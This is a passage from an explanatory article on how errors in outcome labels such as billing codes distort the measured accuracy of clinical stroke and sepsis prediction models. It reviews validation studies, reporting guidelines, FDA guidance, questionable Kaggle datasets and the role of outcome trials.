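| Diagnosis code and procedure code | 662 | 66 | 10% |
| Diagnosis code and notes | 21 | 9 | 43% |
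| Diagnosis code alone | 57 | 11 | 19% |

Requiring a mention in the notes would keep 663 of the 740 confirmed strokes (90%) and raise the label's PPV from 42% to 63%. A procedure code adds little without the notes, presumably because doctors also order the procedures for patients who turn out not to have had a stroke.

The reviewers read only charts with a diagnosis code, so they could not tell how many strokes the codes missed. Another 178 patients had a stroke recorded in their notes but no diagnosis code. A hospital that built its label from notes would count them as cases.

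A label's accuracy also depends on the question it is meant to answer. In earlier work by the same group, a simple combination of codes and notes had a PPV of 88.7% for identifying patients who had ever had a stroke, but 60.6% for identifying those who had a new one. A hospital that tests a model of new strokes against a "stroke, ever" label would not be measuring the model's performance on new strokes.

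Comparing only the number of strokes in two data sources can miss disagreement about which patients had them. *Comparing Claims Data to Stroke and Bleeding* found 1,308 strokes in the American registry and 1,405 in the insurance claims, but only 760 matched. Adding secondary diagnosis codes raised the claims' sensitivity from 58% to 67% but lowered their PPV from 54% to 48%.

*Comparative analysis, applications, and interpretation of electronic health record-based stroke phenotyping methods* (Thangaraj, Kummer and colleagues, 2020) measured how such differences affect a model. Of the 6.4 million patients in Columbia University's records, the hospital's specialist stroke service had seen fewer than 5,000. A standard list of stroke codes selected 79,306, and a wider list covering other diseases of the brain's blood vessels selected 181,698. On chart review, 4–16% of the stroke-service patients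 had not had a stroke, so even the specialists' list had errors.

Thangaraj and colleagues trained models to recognise stroke patients from their records, leaving out the stroke codes. Scored against patients with stroke codes, models trained on either list of codes had AUCs of 0.93 to 0.94, while those trained on stroke-service patients had 0.69 to 0.87. The researchers suggest this is because the stroke service documented procedures and drugs more fully. The inputs that mattered most often were scans of the brain and its arteries, so the models were partly recognising that a patient had been investigated for stroke. They would probably do worse at a hospital that scans fewer people.

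The next test of the code-trained models was harder, with both a new population and a new label. It used UK Biobank, a British research database, and the task was to find people who had reported a stroke but had no stroke code. Only 0.5% of the people in the test were in this group, but the share was between 29% and 80% among those with the highest scores. This is better evidence than another test against codes, because the models could not have succeeded by predicting who gets a stroke code.

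### How far a change of label or database moves the score

In *Can we develop real-world prognostic models using observational healthcare data?*, Reps, Rijnbeek and Ryan (2025) changed the label, the patient group and the database separately and together. They built 475 models of nine outcomes, including heart attack and two kinds of stroke, using five American databases, one German and one Japanese. Each model predicted who would have the outcome for the first time in the following year.

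For each outcome, the researchers wrote three or four label definitions, such as any matching diagnosis code, a code from a hospital stay, or a code from a narrower list. They defined three patient groups, which began at a patient's first visit of 2017, at a flu vaccination, or on 1 January. They applied every model to the test data for every combination and focused on the 237 datasets with at least 1,000 cases.

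The AUC stayed almost the same when only the label definition or only the patient group changed, but it often shifted a lot when the database changed. The predicted risks were much less stable than the AUC. Any of the three changes could make a model's average prediction too high or too low, and could give the same patient a very different risk.

The formula for learned risk predicts this pattern when a new definition misses or adds cases evenly. A model trained at the hospital with 95% label specificity would learn an average risk of 12.5%. At the hospital with 99% specificity, the label marks 8.9% of patients, so the model's predictions would look 40% too high. Reps and colleagues suggest recalibrating a model at each new site, but recalibrating to the local label would lower the average prediction to 8.9%, below the true rate of 10%.

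The stable AUC offers limited reassurance because all the definitions counted diagnosis codes and differed only in strictness, so none would include a patient like the dizzy woman. Reps and colleagues warn that the result may not hold for a highly inaccurate definition. A change of database also alters the patients, the available inputs and the coding habits at the same time, so some of the large shifts between databases may occur because the same label definition has a different error rate in each.

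The AUC can change much more when outcome definitions require different signs and treatments, as Dutta and colleagues found for sepsis. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments*, a review of many models, found higher average AUCs when sepsis was defined by billing codes than by Sepsis-3. It treats the definitions as separate prediction targets and cautions that a lower AUC does not necessarily mean a worse method.

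Comparing published tests is a poor way to find out how the choice of label affects measured performance, because performance can also vary between hospitals that use the same label. Dutta and colleagues list AUCs of 0.63, 0.77 and 0.83 for Epic's original sepsis model, each from a different study with a different definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues tested the same model at four health systems with one definition, and its AUC still ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

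The updated model's performance also varied between health systems, and so did the cut-off it needed. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set the alert at a score of 14 and another at 37. Wong and colleagues point to differences in patients. The model did better where more sepsis began in the emergency department, and that share was 39% at one site and 72% at another. They also note that hospitals differ in how quickly they get a blood count. The Sepsis-3 label requires a culture and antibiotics, so differences in how readily doctors order these could also contribute, but the study cannot separate this effect from the others.

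### A procedure for the second site

A developer can separate these causes by studying the labels at each site along with the model.

1. Compare the labels before scoring the model. Count how many patients get the label at each site, which codes put them there and when. Rao, Shoaibi and colleagues (2025), in *CohortDiagnostics*, present free software that produces such counts for different data sources.
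2. Recheck a random sample of labels at each site, both positive and negative. The same people should review every site, or differences between reviewers will look like differences between hospitals. In New Zealand, one senior neurologist gave the final verdict on the disputed cases from both hospitals.
3. Report the label's error rates beside the model's scores, separately for each site.
4. Score the model against a second label from a different source, such as a registry, a scan or the patient's own report.
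5. Work out how much of any change comes from prevalence, recording, the mix of patients and the model itself.

If the budget for rechecking is small, it usually makes sense to recheck positive labels first. *Implications of outcome misclassification in risk effect modeling in cancer population studies*, a simulation study, advises removing false positives first. Reviewing the charts of 100 patients with a positive label would estimate the label's PPV to within 8 points if it is 80%. The review would also show what share of the confirmed cases the model flagged, without assuming independent errors, but it would give no information about cases the label missed.

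A stricter version of the same label is a weak second label. *Validating ICD code case definitions for condition case ascertainment in multimorbidity measurement* compared requiring one diagnosis code with requiring two for 23 conditions, using the records of 780,873 adults. Requiring two codes barely improved the positive predictive value and excluded many patients. Both versions also depend on the same doctors' diagnoses.

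For the last step, suppose the second hospital differs from the first in three ways at once. Its prevalence is 20% instead of 10%, its label specificity is 99% instead of 95%, and more of its cases are mild. The model flags 95% of severe cases and 70% of mild ones at both hospitals. Mild cases make up 20% of the total at the first hospital, which gives the true sensitivity of 90%, and 60% at the second, which gives 80%. If the label misses mild and severe cases equally often and its errors are independent of the model's, the changes add up like this:

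| Change, added one at a time | Measured sensitivity | True sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 61% | 90% |
| Higher prevalence | 74% | 90% |
| Fewer false positive labels | 86% | 90% |
| More mild cases | 77% | 80% |

The published scores would be 61% at the first hospital and 77% at the second, so the model would seem to have improved, although it misses twice the share of cases at the second. The model is unchanged, since it is equally likely to flag a mild case at either hospital, and the same is true of a severe case. If it had flagged only 60% of mild cases at the second hospital, its true sensitivity there would have been 74%, and the additional six-point drop would have been a real loss of accuracy.

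The split of the rise between prevalence and recording depends on which the developer changes first. If recording changes first, it accounts for 21 points and prevalence for 4, compared with about 12 and 13 in the table. A report should therefore give the combined effect or the split for both orders.

The developer needs checked cases from both hospitals to fill in the last column. In the running example, the grouped sample of 800 scans gave a margin of error of about 5.5 points for sensitivity. With a sample like that from each hospital, the margin of error for the difference between them would be about 8 points, so 1,600 scans in total would be just enough to detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%.

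## Judge a published or regulatory claim

Doctors, reviewers and hospital buyers can rarely recheck a model's labels, so they must work out from a journal paper or device summary what the reported accuracy refers to. Six questions cover most of the problems in the earlier sections, and a good report answers each in a sentence or two. The table uses an invented model that flags possible strokes in patients like the dizzy woman.

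| Question | A sentence that answers it | A sentence that does not |
|---|---|---|
| What is the target? | "The model finds adults with new dizziness who are having a stroke when the doctor first examines them." | "The model detects stroke." |
| What is the label? | "A patient counted as a case if the main discharge code was cerebral infarction." | "We compared the model with the ground truth." |
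| Who set the label, and when? | "Hospital coders assigned the codes after discharge and never saw the model's scores." | "Experts confirmed all the labels." |
| How often is the label wrong? | "We scanned 1,000 randomly chosen patients. The codes found 80 of the 100 strokes and wrongly marked 45 of the other 900." | "Previous research has validated these codes." |
| Do the model and the label share inputs? | "The model uses age, pulse and blood pressure at arrival. The doctors who made the diagnosis also saw these." | "We tested the model on held-out patients." |
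| What changed for patients? | "In a randomised trial, 2.9% of patients were dead or disabled after three months where doctors had the model, and 3.0% where they did not." | "The model could save lives." |

The first two answers show a limit, because discharge codes miss the patients whom doctors send home with a stroke, and the model is for those patients. "Experts confirmed all the labels" is a weak answer to the third question because it leaves out how many experts there were, what they looked at and how often they agreed.

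Few reports answer the fourth question, but a reader can often use an estimate from elsewhere. As the fifth section explains, if a model's errors are independent of the label's, its sensitivity and specificity against that label can add up to no more than the label's PPV plus its NPV. For codes like New Zealand's, which had a PPV of 77%, that limit is at most 177%. Suppose a summary reports 92% sensitivity and 90% specificity against stroke codes, a total of 182%. Unless chance explains the excess, either that hospital's codes have a higher PPV than New Zealand's or the model makes some of the same mistakes as the codes. The buyer should ask the supplier which explanation applies.

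Shared inputs make shared errors more likely, though they do not disqualify a model. The reader should check the list of inputs for treatments, test orders and any measurement that the label's definition uses. If the paper has no such list, the reader cannot answer the fifth question, however many held-out patients the developers tested the model on.

### What the guidance for prediction models asks

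*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons et al., 2024) is a checklist of 27 items for authors to report about models that predict a patient's condition or future health. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen et al., 2025), by an overlapping international group, gives readers questions for judging whether such a model's accuracy figures are likely to be biased. Its intended users include professionals deciding whether to buy a model.

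| Question | What TRIPOD+AI asks authors to report | What PROBAST+AI asks the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The model's purpose and users, and the outcome it predicts | Does the outcome match your intended use? |
| Label | Its definition and the reason for choosing it | Did the study define and assess the outcome appropriately, and in a similar way for everyone? |
| Who and when | How and when assessors set it, their qualifications if it needed interpretation, and any blinding | Was the time between measuring inputs and outcome appropriate? |
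| Error rates | Nothing specific, only a general item on data quality checks | No separate question |
| Shared inputs | The definition and timing of every input | Did assessors set the outcome without using or knowing the inputs? Will the inputs be available when staff use the model? |
| Change for patients | Nothing | No question |

An author can therefore satisfy TRIPOD+AI by defining the label as a billing code and explaining the choice, without estimating how often the code is wrong. The glossary makes this easier by defining the outcome as the event the model predicts and adding that machine learning researchers often call this the label. As a result, the checklist does not separate the condition from the record used to represent it. Collins and colleagues state that the checklist does not prescribe how to develop or test a model and is not a tool for appraising quality.

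PROBAST+AI is a tool for assessing risk of bias, but readers must decide for themselves what it means by "appropriately". Answers range from "yes" to "no", with "no information" for gaps in the report, and a "no" does not automatically mean a high risk of bias. Two careful readers could rate the same stroke code differently. The narrower questions leave less room for disagreement. For example, a reader answering the one about timing would notice if a study had recorded its patients years after their strokes.

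Both documents use terms that can mislead a reader of the earlier sections. In PROBAST+AI, "apparent performance" means a score on the same patients used to build the model, not a score against an imperfect label. "Clinical utility" usually means net benefit, which can be calculated without a trial. If a doctor would scan anyone with at least a 20% risk of stroke, finding one stroke is worth four unnecessary scans, so net benefit subtracts a quarter of a true positive for each false alarm. In the fifth section's example of 10,000 patients, the model's true net benefit is 900 − 900/4 = 675. Measured against the label, it is 765 − 1,035/4 = 506. Net benefit is therefore as vulnerable to label errors as sensitivity is.

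Many papers do not report enough for a reader to answer these questions. Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of bias in studies on prediction models*, applied an older version of PROBAST to 152 machine learning models from 2018 and 2019. For 52% of the models, they could not tell whether the assessors knew the inputs when they set the outcome. For 36%, they could not tell whether the outcome's definition included any of the inputs. Yet they judged that 75% of the studies had determined the outcome appropriately and that only 4% had not. A reviewer can judge a definition appropriate because it is standard or familiar, even if nobody has measured its errors.

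Newer assessment tools have not solved the problem of missing information. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia*, a 2026 review of models for a dangerous complication of pregnancy, used the older PROBAST because ratings with the newer version would mostly have recorded missing information.

### What the guidance for diagnostic tests asks

*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) extends the 2015 STARD checklist to studies of how well AI detects a present condition. The 2015 list already asked authors to describe the reference standard in enough detail for others to repeat it, justify the choice, and state whether the people applying it knew the test's result. The new version has 40 items, 14 of them specific to AI. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial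 Radiology*, a guide for dental researchers, highlights STARD-AI's emphasis on where a dataset came from and how people labelled it. Like TRIPOD+AI, STARD-AI governs what authors disclose, so a paper can follow it fully and still use a poor reference standard.

*QUADAS-3* (Rutjes, 2026) describes a separate tool for judging the reference standard. Reviewers now compare each study with an ideal trial of the test's accuracy and rate each accuracy estimate separately, whereas the previous version rated the whole study. This suits surrogate labels well because, if a study scores a model against both billing codes and a panel's verdicts, reviewers can trust one figure and not the other.

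### What American regulators ask

The US Food and Drug Administration's 2007 statistical guidance on diagnostic tests reserves the words "sensitivity" and "specificity" for comparisons with a reference standard, which it defines, like STARD 2015, as the best available method. For comparisons with any other method, it recommends "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement", which are calculated the same way. A buyer who sees these terms in a device summary should ask what the device was compared with. The guidance also advises against rechecking only the patients on whom the test and its comparator disagree.

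In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance asking manufacturers of AI devices to describe how they established the reference standard and how uncertain it is. FDA guidance is a nonbinding recommendation, and whether a method is the best available is a matter of medical and regulatory opinion.

Most AI medical devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already authorised. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, point out that this route does not require an independent prospective trial, so gaps in evidence can pass from one device to the next. Errors in a label could carry over in the same way. If the first device was evaluated against a flawed reference standard, a second device can match its reported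 performance by making the same mistakes.

Abulibdeh and colleagues searched for the trials behind every AI device that the FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025. Of the 1,357 devices, 34 (2.5%) had a link to a registered trial. They describe these trials as prospective, but their own breakdown lists four as retrospective. The main outcome was accuracy or another surrogate in 28 of the 34, and a process measure, such as speed of work, in three. Only three measured an outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to function.

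The true number of trials is probably higher. The team took trial numbers from the FDA's summary pages, some of which it could not read in full, and did not search systematically for unregistered studies. It also had no comparison group of devices without AI, so the gap may be common to medical devices in general. Still, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) also found few trials, with six randomised trials across 691 devices. Of the 305 devices whose summaries stated how the manufacturer had collected its data, 252 (83%) relied on retrospective data. The labels in such studies often come from existing records, unless the manufacturer paid experts to relabel the data.

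### Datasets of unknown origin

For some published models, it is impossible to tell what the label is. Gibson, White and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, checked two public patient datasets from the data-sharing website Kaggle, one on stroke and one on diabetes, against nine TRIPOD+AI items. These items cover matters such as when, where, why and how the data were collected. The datasets met none of them, according to QUT (2026), the lead author's university.

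The team found 125 peer-reviewed studies that had built models on these tables. There was evidence that three of the models had been used in clinical practice, one appeared in a patent for a medical device, and 86 review articles cited the models. The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets* reports that developers had turned 11 more models into computer or phone tools, including two stroke risk calculators that were still online.

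Retraction Watch's *'Comically bad' datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* reports that the datasets contain thousands of duplicated patients and very few missing values, which is unusual for real records. Researchers who used the stroke data gave incompatible accounts of its origin, including clinics in Bangladesh and a consulting firm's records. One author defended the data by citing 25 other articles that had used it.

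Gibson and colleagues conclude only that nobody can verify the data, and none of this proves that the data are invented. But a reader cannot tell whether a 1 in the stroke column stands for a scan, a billing code, a patient's recollection or a made-up number, so a high AUC shows only that the model predicts that column well. The duplicates can also inflate the AUC, because copies of one patient's record may end up in both the training and test data. PROBAST+AI has a question about this kind of leak.

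Journals had retracted seven of the articles by July 2026. That month Kaggle removed a different dataset, photographs that supposedly showed people with strokes but included film stars and people with Bell's palsy, which also causes facial droop. According to Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026), Kaggle acted on a copyright complaint from a dental journal after earlier complaints about the data's quality had failed, and it left the stroke table online. Kaggle says its datasets are for practice and benchmarking, not for medical decisions.

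The study covers two datasets that looked suspicious from the start, so it does not show how common the problem is. The team plans to audit 100 more. A reviewer can ask for the name of the hospital or registry, the dates of collection and the definition of the outcome, and reject a clinical claim that lacks them.

In the 2026 editorial *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues call unreliable labels perhaps the most fundamental flaw in medical machine learning. They would have journals require at least external validation, tests of robustness across settings, and reports of calibration and uncertainty. But a model could meet all these requirements even if its labels were wrong in the same way everywhere, so the list should also include a checked sample of labels.

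### What a trial on patients can settle

A randomised trial of a model measures whether patients do better when staff have access to it, which an accuracy study does not. The result depends on whether staff notice the alert and act on it, whether the treatment works, and how much harm false alarms do. If the outcome is death or disability, the trial can also show that a model scores well only because it reproduces errors in its label.

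The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to have their mammograms read either with AI support or by two radiologists, the usual practice. Its main outcome was the rate of cancers diagnosed between screening rounds. Finding more harmless tumours would raise a tool's count of detected cancers but would not lower that rate.

Evidence of how prediction models affect care is rare. *Prognostic Models for Incident Hypertension*, a 2026 overview of six reviews of models that predict high blood pressure, reports that none of the six found a study of the models' effect on care.

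A good trial result does not prove that the label was right. Suppose a sepsis alert reduces deaths because a nurse examines every flagged patient and finds bleeding, dehydration and drug reactions as well as infections. The alert is useful, but the claim that it detects sepsis is still unproven, and a doctor who relied on it to withhold antibiotics from an unflagged patient could do harm. A hospital without nurses to make the extra visits might see no benefit. A trial that finds no benefit also does not show that the model is inaccurate, because staff may have ignored it or had no effective treatment.

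The main objection to demanding a trial for every device is that patients would wait years for useful tools. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that a software version may be obsolete by the time its trial ends. Trials can also be impractically large. Suppose that 4% of 10,000 dizzy patients are having a stroke, and that doctors miss 40% of these 400 strokes, or 160. If the model finds 90% of the missed strokes, or 144, and prompt treatment saves one in ten of those patients from death or disability, about 14 people benefit. If 300 of the 10,000 would die or be disabled without the model, the trial has to detect a drop from 3.00% to 2.86%. It would need about 430,000 patients to have an 80% chance of doing so.

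Abulibdeh and colleagues propose three stages of evidence: tests on existing data before authorisation, a prospective study of at least 500 patients around the time of authorisation, and an outcome trial of at least 2,000 patients afterwards. Running the outcome trial after authorisation answers much of the objection about delay. But 2,000 patients would be far too few for the dizziness model, because a trial of that size could reliably detect a fall from 3% only if the rate dropped to about 1.2% or lower.

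An accuracy study can be enough without an outcome trial if earlier trials have shown that treating the condition helps and the model finds the same kind of patient as those trials enrolled. Many devices could reasonably reach patients this way. But the reference standard must identify the condition those trials treated, so a manufacturer that asks to skip the outcome trial should have to supply stronger evidence about its label, including error rates from a randomly chosen sample of patients.
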